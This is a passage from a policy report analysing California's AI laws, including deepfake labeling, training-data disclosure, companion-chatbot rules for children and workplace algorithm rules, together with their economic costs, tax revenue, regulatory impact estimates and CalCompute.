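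SB 1000 also dropped the rule that developers offer users a visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabeled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for an ordinary person to learn where a picture came from. Both arguments have merit, but the platform rules should serve much of the same purpose as a visible label, at least on the largest sites. They help less with pictures received in private messages.

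The same bill removed the original threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now covers hobbyists. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year without labels could therefore cost a student who publishes an image generator about $1.8 million, which would be ruinous, though the same penalty would be trivial for Google.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in the act. Someone who downloads a model can often delete the step that adds the watermark. The developer must respond within 72 hours if it knows that an identifiable licensee has violated the act, but it doesn't have to look for violations. From January 2027, websites that host models may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the labels, which should make unlabeled generators harder to find. A determined fraudster can still get one from a site abroad. The act will probably help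 people recognize AI content that is shared carelessly, but it will do little to prevent deliberate deception.

### Training data

AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system before they make it publicly available. The law has no size threshold and applies to systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022, whether or not users pay. It lists twelve items, which cover:

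- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and when it first used them.
- **Contents:** roughly how many data points there are and of what types, and whether they include copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- **Preparation and purpose:** how the developer cleaned or changed the data, how the data serve the system's purpose, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

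Systems are exempt if their only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, or if developers make them for national security and offer them only to federal bodies.

The summary might help a hospital decide whether a model was trained on suitable medical records, or help a customer avoid a product that used personal information. It helps an individual author much less. A developer must disclose whether the data include copyrighted works, but a "high-level summary" does not have to list them, so a novelist could read that a model was trained on several trillion words of books and websites, some under copyright, and still not know whether her novel was among them.

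A more detailed list would be more useful, but it would also give competitors more information, which is part of xAI's objection to the law. It would be long, too, because a large model's training data may include billions of web pages.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has posted a summary, but they can rarely check its accuracy because the data stay on the company's servers. The statute also sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general could probably treat a missing summary as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but would likely need internal documents or a whistleblower to prove that a summary was false.

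### Children and companion chatbots

A companion chatbot can act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. SB 243 defines it as an AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps that sell companionship. The law exempts customer service bots.

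Since 1 January 2026 (Pillsbury), companies have had to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. They must also keep a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users in crisis to help. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) lists further duties toward users they know are minors. Companies must remind these users every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit material. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

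A company could avoid the extra duties by not finding out how old its users were. AB 1064, which the legislature passed in the same session, would have gone much further by keeping children away from any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, or engaging in sexually explicit conversation.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought its restrictions might amount to a complete ban. He wrote in his veto message (California Legislature, *AB 1064*) that the state cannot prepare children for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". His reading of the bill was plausible, because no current developer could honestly promise that its chatbot was incapable of giving a harmful answer. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every million conversations, 10 million conversations will produce about ten of them,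 and its developer can foresee that. Supporters could reply that a product with that flaw should not be sold to children.

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to take reasonable measures instead of guaranteeing a result. Its name, Adam's Law, honors Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with an AI chatbot. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also give children these default settings, which only a parent can change:

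- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17
- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day in total

If the company believes a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent (unless this would put the child at risk) or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not sell children's personal information or use their conversations to target advertising at them.

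The law also lists 14 things that a company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from doing with a child. Evaluators can easily test whether a chatbot claims to be conscious or simulates romantic interest. They will find it harder to agree on when praise is "disproportionate to the context", or when comforting an unhappy child becomes encouraging the child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. The time limits are much easier to apply, because an evaluator can open a child's account and wait an hour.

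The protections depend on knowing who is a child. Companies can rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, which another state law requires from January 2027. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji note that users enter their own age under that law and don't have to upload identification. This protects their privacy, but a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 will get the adult version. A company can instead give every user the children's protections. This requires no age checks but would annoy adults.

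A company can also avoid most of the law by excluding children, which may be cheaper for a small app than building parental controls and assessing each version. If many companies do this, SB 1119 could partly bring about the ban that Newsom wanted to avoid, although companies willing to meet its requirements can still serve children legally.

Large operators must have an independent child-safety audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. They also need one before releasing a modified chatbot if their own assessment shows the change increases the risk to children. The auditor examines the company's tests, safeguards and internal controls. The attorney general and the public each get a summary, and the attorney general can demand the full report "for cause".

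Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This probably exempts most apps built only for companionship. The exemption saves them a large expense, but a small company can still have many young users. SB 1119 relies on AB 1405 for most of its rules about auditors, but the AI Auditor Registry doesn't have to open until the day the first audits are due, so a large company that finishes its audit in 2028 can probably use an unregistered auditor.

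Enforcement is stronger than under SB 53. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently left memory switched on for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. SB 53 has no comparable rule for counting violations.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue for damages. This right covers violations of the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and chatbot behavior, but not a missing risk assessment or audit. The child must prove that the violation caused the harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial losses must exceed $1,000. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found no similar right in the session's other AI and privacy laws. The right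 to sue lets families act when prosecutors are too busy, which may matter because nobody knows how many companies the law covers. The California Legislature's *SB 1119*, a fiscal analysis of an earlier version of the bill, cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide.

The Senate passed the law with no votes against it. In *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies opposed the March version unless the legislature amended it, but called the bill a step in the right direction. They also preferred negotiating in the legislature to the ballot initiatives on children and AI.

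SB 1119 seems to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so they would end on the usual date of 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace them start on 1 July. For those six months, companies would still need a suicide protocol, but neither law would require break reminders for children or measures against sexually explicit conversations. Other laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material would still apply. The legislature could close the gap with an urgency statute in January.

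### Discipline, dismissal and layoffs

Employers increasingly use software to score workers' speed, attendance or sales. From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will regulate how they use those scores. Under the enacted text, an employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the software (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

Suppose a program ranks 300 call center workers and recommends firing the bottom ten:

- If the company fires them **solely** because of the ranking, it breaks the law.
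- If it relies **primarily** on the ranking, a human must first corroborate the result. Each worker must get a written notice that software was the main basis for the decision and that a human reviewed it, and can ask for a description of the personal data it used.
- If the ranking is only **one factor among several**, these duties don't apply.

The law makes it harder for a company to claim that every firing belongs in the last group. Once someone shows that the employer used the software to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The human check could still be superficial, because the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data the program used. A manager could confirm that a worker took fewer calls than her colleagues without learning that she handled the hardest ones.

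The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said in a statement published by the Governor of California that workers had demanded rules on workplace AI and that the new laws would "ensure human oversight over this technology". CalChamber led the opposition and argued that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale.

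CalChamber has a point that the definitions are vague. The law covers any process derived from data analytics that produces a simplified output, such as a score, to help people make decisions. Databases and calculators are exempt, but a spreadsheet that ranks salespeople might count. The law also doesn't define "primarily". The federation would presumably reply that an employer should be able to explain why it fired someone, even if the definition is vague.

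The final law is much weaker than earlier drafts. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' rights to sue and to get a copy of their last 12 months of data. They also made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional instead of mandatory. They replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped "deactivation", the word app companies use for cutting off a driver. The law therefore probably doesn't protect Uber and Lyft drivers, whom Proposition 22 treats as contractors, even though software manages much of their work.

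The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The call center would owe $5,000 if it ignored the law for all ten workers and each counted as one violation. Prosecutors can also seek court orders and punitive damages, which may deter employers more. The law exempts a unionized workplace if its contract waives the law and protects workers from management by algorithm, which gives employers a reason to negotiate those protections.

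An employer that gives the notice required by SB 947 doesn't have to give a similar one under most other state laws, but it must still follow the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions if they cover it. A large employer may therefore have to notify workers before it uses a system and again after it fires someone. SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would itself have required both notices. He had suggested waiting to see how the privacy rules worked, but he signed SB 947 before those rules took effect.

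**The layoff-notice law**, SB 951, requires employers to disclose when automation is a substantial cause of large layoffs. California already requires 60 days' notice when a workplace that has had 75 or more employees in the past year lays off at least 50 within 30 days. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must also state how many jobs it affects, which tasks the technology will take over, and what type of system the employer is using. The state's Employment Development Department will publish quarterly summaries.

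The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill was needed because legislators lack reliable data on when AI contributes to layoffs. The labor federation, which sponsored this bill too, had also wanted job protections. The earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 951* would have given displaced workers the first chance at other jobs with the same employer and barred firing them without good cause during the notice period, but legislators removed both rights.

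The data may be poor. The employer decides whether to attribute a layoff to AI, and it can often cite weak sales or a reorganization instead. New York added a question about automation to its layoff form in March 2025, and in the first months no employer answered yes. California asks for more detail, but only from employers that admit AI was a substantial cause. An employer that lays off 49 people a month doesn't have to give notice, and neither does one that stops hiring junior programmers. The law partly covers hiring by requiring the department to report on it to the legislature by January 2028. Surveys that keep employers' names confidential might produce more honest answers.

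Other 2026 laws restrict workplace surveillance. AB 1331 bars employers from monitoring workers in bathrooms, and AB 1883 limits tools that collect neural data or recognize emotions, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Compliance with the bathroom ban is very easy to check because an inspector can look for the device.

### Health and likeness

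In healthcare, California mostly extends licensed professionals' existing duties to cover AI. A 2025 law, AB 489, forbids AI products from implying that they are licensed clinicians or that their advice comes from one. The licensing boards that pursue fake doctors enforce it, so the state did not need a new agency. Laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 protect clinicians' right to use their own judgment when software recommends a treatment. They also require developers of clinical tools to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. That duty will be harder to enforce than AB 489, because a board can find a false claim by reading an advertisement but needs patient data and statisticians to find bias.

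The likeness laws protect people's faces and voices. Since 2020, victims of sexual deepfakes have been able to sue the people who make them. A 2025 law, AB 621, strengthened that right and extended liability to services that knowingly help. Pillsbury puts damages at up to $250,000 for malicious conduct. The September 2026 laws update the civil and criminal rules on impersonation to cover AI deepfakes. Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that would have required AI tools to warn users about illegal impersonation, because he doubted that a warning would stop wrongdoers.

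Rules that make platforms police deepfakes are more vulnerable in court. In 2025 a federal judge struck down major parts of a California law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes, because federal law preempts such rules by shielding platforms from most liability for what their users post. The impersonation laws are probably safer where they apply to the person who made the fake.

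## Estimating the economic costs and benefits

An AI rule costs companies money when their staff spend time complying with it. It costs the state money if those companies then hire fewer people, sell less or move away. To estimate either cost, an economist has to compare what happens in California with the rule to what would happen without it. Most disputes about the estimates are over what would happen without the rule.

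### What the state budget gains from AI

California's tax revenue from the AI boom comes mainly from employees' pay. Large technology companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. When the shares vest (the employee then owns them outright), the state taxes their value as ordinary income. The employer typically sells some to cover the tax. If 1,000 of an engineer's shares vest each year and the share price doubles, her taxable pay in shares also doubles.

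Stock pay at ten large California technology companies now produces about $14 billion a year in state income tax withholding, according to a December 2026 update on the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* page. That is about 13% of all state income tax withholding and nearly 40% of its growth so far in 2026. The figures exclude Anthropic, which just went public and will soon start withholding tax on its employees' shares.

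The state's standard withholding rate on stock pay is 10.23%, so $14 billion in withholding implies roughly $137 billion of pay in shares. If those companies' share prices fell by 10% and nothing else changed, the state would lose about $1.4 billion a year in withholding. It would also collect less tax on investors' gains when they sell.

Forecasters have underestimated California's tax revenue during the boom. In May 2026, the State of California's *May Revision — 2026-27* raised the governor's January forecast for the three largest taxes by $16.5 billion over three years. The Legislative Analyst's Office raised the same forecast by $25 billion that month, almost entirely because of income tax, according to CalTax (2026), a taxpayers' association. By September, projected tax revenue over the three-year budget window was $53 billion above what the 2025 budget had assumed, according to a Senate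 Republican analysis cited in Marsden (2026), *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*.

In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office still projected a $2 billion shortfall at the end of the 2027–28 fiscal year and much larger ones after that. It described the boom as an apparent speculative bubble. Technology shares in the Nasdaq-100 index have risen more than 150% since late 2022, and state income tax collections have grown at twice their normal rate over the past three fiscal years.

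The Legislative Analyst's Office's main forecast assumes less revenue than recent collections suggest, to guard against a downturn. The office also modeled a crash over the course of 2027. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that the resulting deficits would reach $15 billion a year by 2028–29 under the main forecast and $35 billion after a crash. Gabe Petek, who heads the office, said that closing even the $15 billion gap would require undoing essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20 or passing a new tax bigger than the existing one on top earners.

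Past market downturns support the warning. Major ones have cut California's income tax revenue by 30% for three years, according to a March 2026 post on the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog*, although short ones did little lasting damage. The state has saved some of the windfall, but not in a form that would help much in a crash. It put $6.4 billion into a temporary account for use in 2027–28, but neither the governor's finance department nor the legislature's analysts count that account as a reserve, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *2026-27 Budget Overview of Spending Plan* (2026).

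The boom has done less for employment. The Legislative Analyst's Office reported that California businesses lost 20,000 jobs in the first part of 2025, and that the state ended the year with slightly fewer payroll jobs than it started with. A few highly paid people can generate a lot of tax revenue without creating many jobs for others. CalMatters pointed out that the state's reliance on AI is risky because the technology may disappoint investors, or may succeed and threaten people's livelihoods.

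Both sides of the regulation debate can use these figures. Opponents can argue that a state this dependent on a few companies should be careful not to hurt them. Supporters can answer that share prices also fall after accidents and scandals, and that a state whose budget is so exposed to one industry has a stake in preventing them. The figures don't show that any AI rule has moved a share price.

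### How California estimates the cost of a rule

When a California agency proposes a regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a year, it must publish a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment. The assessment must estimate the effects on jobs, businesses, investment, innovation and the state's competitiveness, and compare the proposal with a stricter and a looser alternative. The Department of Finance reviews the assessment. The requirement applies to agency regulations, not statutes, so SB 53 did not need an assessment.

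The best example of a cost estimate in AI policy covers the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), economists at the consulting firm Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and at Sacramento State, estimated that the whole privacy package would cost $3.5 billion in its first year. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2 billion of this and the rules on automated decisions for $835 million.

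They built the $835 million from three numbers:

1. **Time.** They assumed that a business would need about one quarter of a year to comply, with someone working on it for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. That is 240 to 360 hours.
2. **Wages.** They used $91.14 an hour, the rate for a software developer, which gives $21,874 to $32,810 per business.
3. **Businesses.** They didn't know how many companies used the technology, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses that the privacy law covers.

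The three scenarios average about 30,500 businesses. At 300 hours each and $91.14 an hour, the total cost is about $835 million. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, since the lowest combination gives $286 million and the highest gives $1.7 billion, about six times as much.

The economists adapted the hours from what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. They counted only the work that the new rules would add to what existing law already required. That is the right method, but it requires a guess about which work belongs to which law. For example, they expected that some companies would already be doing part of the work because of Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since replaced with a weaker law.

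Annual costs after the first year are assumed to be 15% to 30% of the first-year cost, or $4,100 to $8,200 for the average business.

The economists then put the costs of the whole package into a model of the state's economy. In the model, $3.5 billion of direct costs reduced investment by $31 billion and employment by 98,000 in the first year, because companies invest less when they expect lower profits. Job losses peaked at 126,000 in 2030, but by 2036 a predicted fall in cybercrime led to a gain of 241,000 jobs.

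### What critics found

The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but questioned the results. The assessment called the first-year drop in investment "small", although it was 5.5% of all investment in the state. It then projected that investment would be nearly 36% higher by 2036, including in industries that the rules didn't directly affect. The department asked for an explanation of both changes. It also noted that the tax revenue percentages implied that the state collected about $2 trillion a year, many times the true figure.

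The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a harsher review. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, argued that the assessment left out the tens of thousands of out-of-state companies that sell to Californians, as well as employee benefits, which would add at least 30% to wages. They thought the largest omission was the continuing cost of offering people an alternative to the automated system.

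A simple example supports their last point. If a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and 2% of applicants opt out, its staff must review 2,000 applications by hand. At one hour each and $50 an hour, that costs $100,000 a year, more than ten times the assessment's figure for an average business. At the same rates, a company with 50 applications a year would spend $50.

Genest and Williams also found an arithmetic error in the estimate of benefits. To project losses from cybercrime, the economists had divided the total percentage increase since 2016 by the number of years, then compounded the result. Losses from one common fraud, in which criminals impersonate a business contact by email, had grown about 4.6-fold in seven years. The economists calculated annual growth of 44.8%, but the rate that produces a 4.6-fold increase is 24.3%. Over the next 13 years, losses would grow 123-fold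 at the first rate and 17-fold at the second.

With the correct rates, projected losses to California businesses in 2036 fell from $105 billion to $9 billion. The assessment had estimated benefits of about $66 billion that year by assuming that reported losses were a fifth of the true total and that the rules would prevent 12.6% of that total. The same assumptions applied to the corrected losses give benefits of about $5.8 billion, still far above the roughly $460 million that the assessment expected the package to cost that year. So the error didn't by itself reverse the conclusion, which depends much more on whether the rules would prevent 12.6% of losses. Genest and Williams found no good evidence for that figure.

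None of those benefits came from the rules on automated decisions. The economists thought it was too hard to measure the value of learning why a computer rejected your loan application, or of having a human review it, so they described that value in words. The model therefore included $835 million in costs for those rules and no benefits. This problem is common in regulatory economics, and it gives an advantage to whichever side has numbers to cite. In a letter quoted by the National Law Review, legislators who opposed the draft told the agency that the draft would cost $3.5 billion and eliminate 98,000 jobs.

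### How the estimate fell

In May 2025 the agency narrowed its draft, mainly by covering fewer uses of automated technology. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported that the agency expected this to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64%. The estimated cost of the automated-decision rules fell by 83%, which implies a drop from $835 million to about $142 million. The ten-year cost estimate for the whole package fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

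Despite its flaws, the estimate was useful because it showed the board which provisions were expensive. Tom Kemp, the agency's director, said that costs should keep falling over time and that the expected benefits were much higher, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. But the changes that saved money also removed people's right to opt out of some automated decisions and of having their data train AI. Nobody had estimated the monetary value of those rights, so removing them appeared to have no downside.

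### A rough estimate for SB 53

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for SB 53, but the method is easy to apply. As an illustration, suppose a large frontier developer needs ten people to write its safety framework, run the required assessments, prepare reports and handle whistleblower complaints. If each costs $300,000 a year including benefits, the total is $3 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost of ten staff as a share of revenue |
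|---|---|
| $50 million | 6% |
| $500 million | 0.6% |
| $50 billion | 0.006% |

Much of the compliance work does not grow with sales. A safety framework takes about as long to write whether the model has ten thousand customers or a billion. As a share of revenue, the same $3 million is therefore a thousand times larger for the smallest company than for the largest. This difference is the economic case for SB 53's revenue threshold. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue doesn't have to write a framework, and one employee could probably handle its lighter duties for $300,000, or 0.6% of revenue.

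Even $3 million probably overstates what the law costs a large developer, since most already had safety frameworks. If seven of the ten people would have had the same jobs anyway, the law adds only $900,000.

A rule that delays a product can cost far more than one that requires paperwork. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, a one-month delay would postpone about $417 million in sales, or 139 times the cost of the ten staff. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, so it should cause little delay. An emergency suspension under AB 1 or a waiting period under SB 27 could cause a long delay, and counting only compliance staff would miss most of the cost of those bills.

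Economists can also calculate how much a rule must reduce the risk of disaster to justify its cost. If five large developers each spend $3 million a year, the annual cost is $15 million. The law would have to reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1.5 percentage points a year to justify that cost. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.015 points would be enough. The calculation doesn't establish whether SB 53 achieves either reduction, but it shows that legislators disagree mostly about the size and likelihood of disasters and hardly at all about the cost of staff.

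### Whether rules drive companies away

The claim that regulation will push AI companies out of California can be roughly tested. If the claim is true, AI companies' headquarters, investment and hiring in the state should all have declined after the fight over SB 1047 in 2024 or the passage of SB 53 in 2025.

**Headquarters.** The governor's office counted 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California in September 2023 and 32 a year later. It has reported 32 or 33 ever since, including in September 2026, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect. The only real decline came before the state had any law on frontier models, and it may not mean that any company left, because new start-ups replace old ones on such lists every year.

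In 2024 more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups went to companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to figures the governor's office cited when Newsom signed SB 53. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, put the share at about 60% in 2025, or $122 billion out of $202 billion. Much of that money came from a few very large deals with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total is a poor guide to the prospects of an ordinary start-up.

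Stanford's AI Index found that California had 15.7% of American job postings for AI skills in 2024, up from about 15% in 2023. Texas had 8.8% in 2024, and New York had 5.8%.

Technology companies do not appear to be leaving California in large numbers. In December 2025, two months after SB 53 became law, the Legislative Analyst's Office valued the state's five largest technology companies at $15 trillion and found that California companies made up more than 60% of the Nasdaq-100's value.

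The companies that did leave usually gave other reasons. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, and blamed a California law on schools and gender identity. Some technology billionaires cut their ties with California at the end of 2025, just before the residency cutoff for a proposed tax on billionaires. Companies often build big data centers in states such as Texas because land and power are cheaper there. Industrial customers in California pay more than twice the national average for electricity.

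SB 53 may have reduced AI investment in California even though there has been no exodus of companies, because the boom could have hidden the loss. To estimate a law's effect, economists often compare the change in the regulated place with the change in a similar place that has no such law. If AI hiring grew 20% in California and 26% in comparable states after a law passed, the estimated effect would be a loss of six percentage points of growth, even though hiring in California rose. The method works only if hiring would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both places, and no other state has an AI industry much like California's.

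Research on Europe's privacy regulation suggests which costs to look for. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the regulation took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's store and found that about a third disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Many products were never launched, which can happen even if no company relocates.

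The European evidence is the best argument against relying on the headquarters count alone. The R Street Institute column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* conceded that most of the AI laws California passed in 2025 are manageable for the industry, but argued that new laws "often suffocate ideas a little at a time". But the European evidence is more relevant to broad rules than to SB 53. Europe's regulation covers nearly every company that handles personal data, while SB 53 covers a few developers that can easily afford lawyers. If California's laws are discouraging start-ups, the more likely causes are the rules that apply to companies of any size, such as those on training data and image labels.

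How a rule is written also affects whether a company would benefit from leaving. SB 53 applies regardless of where a developer has its headquarters, so a company that moved to Austin but kept its California customers would still be covered. Oldham's proposed initiative would have regulated companies that do substantial AI research in California, so a company could have escaped it by moving its laboratory. This is another reason, besides the Commerce Clause, to base a company's duties on its sales in the state.

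The location of a company's headquarters is also a poor guide to tax revenue. California taxes a company's profits according to the share of its sales in the state, regardless of where it is headquartered. Income tax depends mostly on where employees live and work. If employees who earn 1% of the stock pay at the ten companies moved out of state, California would eventually lose about $140 million a year. Legislators who want to protect the budget should watch where companies hire researchers more closely than where they put their headquarters.

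### What different state laws cost

A company that sells in every state may have to interpret and follow fifty versions of the same rule. The main economic argument against this, which Thierer (2025) made to Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, is that AI products become more useful and cheaper per customer as more people use them, so rules that split up the national market waste some of that advantage. He noted that three Democratic governors, in Colorado, Connecticut and New York, had also worried about a patchwork of state rules.

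The most quoted estimate is from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank skeptical of most technology regulation, which calculated in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate assumed that every state would pass such a law, but fewer than half have. Counts of AI bills can mislead in the same way. Thierer cited more than 1,000 pending bills, but the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025, many of them on narrow subjects such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI.

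The cost of complying with several states' AI laws depends on how much the laws overlap. Suppose a developer spends $3 million to comply with the first state's law. If each later law requires the same amount of new work, the total is $9 million for three states and $150 million for fifty. If 90% of the work carries over, each later state adds $300,000, so the total is $3.6 million for three states and $17.7 million for fifty.

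| States with a law | No overlap | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $3 million |
| 3 | $9 million | $3.6 million |
| 50 | $150 million | $17.7 million |

For frontier models, the real situation is closer to the right-hand column because New York and Illinois largely followed California. The biggest extra cost is probably Illinois's annual audits. States agree less in other areas. Thierer warned that they define even basic terms such as "high risk" AI differently, so a company may have to analyze one product several times before it knows which duties apply.

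Supporters of state regulation answer that when other states copy California's law, it becomes something like a national standard. Opponents partly agree, but they see this as a drawback. Thierer argues that states can't experiment with policy when one or two large states effectively set the rules for everybody.

The more one of these complaints applies to a law, the less the other does. If companies follow California's rule everywhere, they pay for only one compliance system, but opponents can object that people in other states had no say in the rule. If every state writes its own rule, companies pay for many systems, but each state's voters get the law they chose. Opponents can fairly object to California setting national rules through SB 53, and to the cost of differing state rules on hiring software, but they can't fully apply both complaints to the same law.

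A single federal law would remove most of the duplication. Developers would gain the most, followed by customers if competition led developers to pass on the savings. Residents of states with stricter rules would lose protection if Congress chose a weaker standard. The savings in the table are trivial for a few frontier developers with billions in revenue, but they could determine whether a small state is worth selling in for thousands of small companies that make hiring or healthcare software.

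### CalCompute

California also tries to increase the benefits of AI by spending public money. SB 53 planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, for researchers who can't afford what the large developers use. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes a 14-member group within GovOps that is to design it. The head of GovOps chooses eight academics, researchers or technical experts, the Assembly's speaker picks three members from labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee picks three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists.

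The group must propose a framework for a cloud platform that the public fully owns, including the staff to run it and help people use it. The group must also try to place the platform within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The framework is due by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, California's register of required reports showed no filing.

SB 53 supplied no money, so the group's work depends on an appropriation. Building the cluster would cost far more than designing it. New York's Empire AI, a similar project, began with about $400 million from the state, universities and donors. Anthropic alone spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about four days, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026.

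CalCompute therefore can't compete with the leading developers, but it could still be useful. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million a year would buy 50 million chip-hours, more than enough to train one model with a trillion parameters. Split equally among 500 research teams, that would give each 100,000 chip-hours, plenty for testing how existing models fail or for training small ones.

University researchers, small start-ups and independent safety evaluators would gain the most from a public computing cluster. Evaluators could use it to run open-weight models for investigations like METR's, without free credits from the company under investigation. Taxpayers and donors would pay for it. Requiring the state to own the platform protects researchers from sudden price increases, but it means the public would own chips that lose much of their value within a few years. Renting would be more flexible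 and would let the state test demand before building anything.

The larger difficulty is paying to run CalCompute every year. The state could reasonably buy equipment with a windfall that may vanish in a crash, but it would be unwise to rely on that money for annual salaries and electricity. If the legislature funds the cluster in a good year without setting aside money to run it, CalCompute could be among the first things it cuts in a bad year.

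### Workers who lose their jobs

Newsom's May 2026 executive order concerns workers whom the AI boom may hurt. It can't raise unemployment benefits or make employers pay for retraining, because either change would take a statute.

Unemployment benefits for workers displaced by AI could be expensive for California. The state pays unemployed workers at most $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 each. If AI displaced 100,000 people and each drew the full amount, the benefits would cost $1.17 billion. The state's unemployment fund already owes the federal government about $20 billion, which it borrowed mostly during the pandemic.

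California employers fund unemployment benefits through a payroll tax on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. An AI company therefore pays tax on the same $7,000 for an engineer who earns $500,000 as a restaurant does for a dishwasher, and most of the money for benefits doesn't come from the people who gain from AI. The income tax on the engineer's shares goes into the state's general fund. If legislators want the AI boom to pay for the disruption it causes, they could move some general fund revenue into retraining or benefits, or apply the payroll tax to more of each salary. The second option would also raise costs for employers that have nothing to do with AI.

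Any plan to help displaced workers needs better evidence on how many people AI is displacing. The layoff notices that SB 951 requires from January 2027 will provide some, though employers have reasons to attribute layoffs to other causes. A sensible evaluation of a retraining program would compare trainees with similar people who didn't take part, because many displaced workers find new jobs without help. If 60% of trainees and 55% of the comparison group are working a year later, the program helped about one trainee in 20 find work. At $10,000 per trainee, each additional job would cost $200,000.

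### Data centers, power and water

Data centers bring tax revenue, and some states have competed for them with tax exemptions. At California's minimum sales tax rate of 7.25%, a purchase of $1 billion in taxable servers yields $72.5 million, so an exemption is expensive unless the data center would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Other states are reconsidering their exemptions. In July 2025, Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for electricity used by qualifying data centers, Marsden reported.

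A new data center can raise or lower household electricity bills. A utility spreads its large fixed costs for power lines, substations and wildfire prevention over all its customers. The data center pays part of those costs but may also require new equipment.

Suppose a utility has to recover $10 billion a year in fixed costs, and a large data center would contribute $280 million toward them. If connecting and serving the data center adds $100 million a year in new costs, other customers pay $180 million less, or 1.8%. If it adds $500 million, they pay $220 million more, or 2.2%. Pacific Gas & Electric has told customers to expect savings of 1% to 2% for each gigawatt of new data center demand. That is plausible where the grid has spare capacity, but less so where the utility has to build a lot. Households could face large costs if the utility builds for a data center that never opens.

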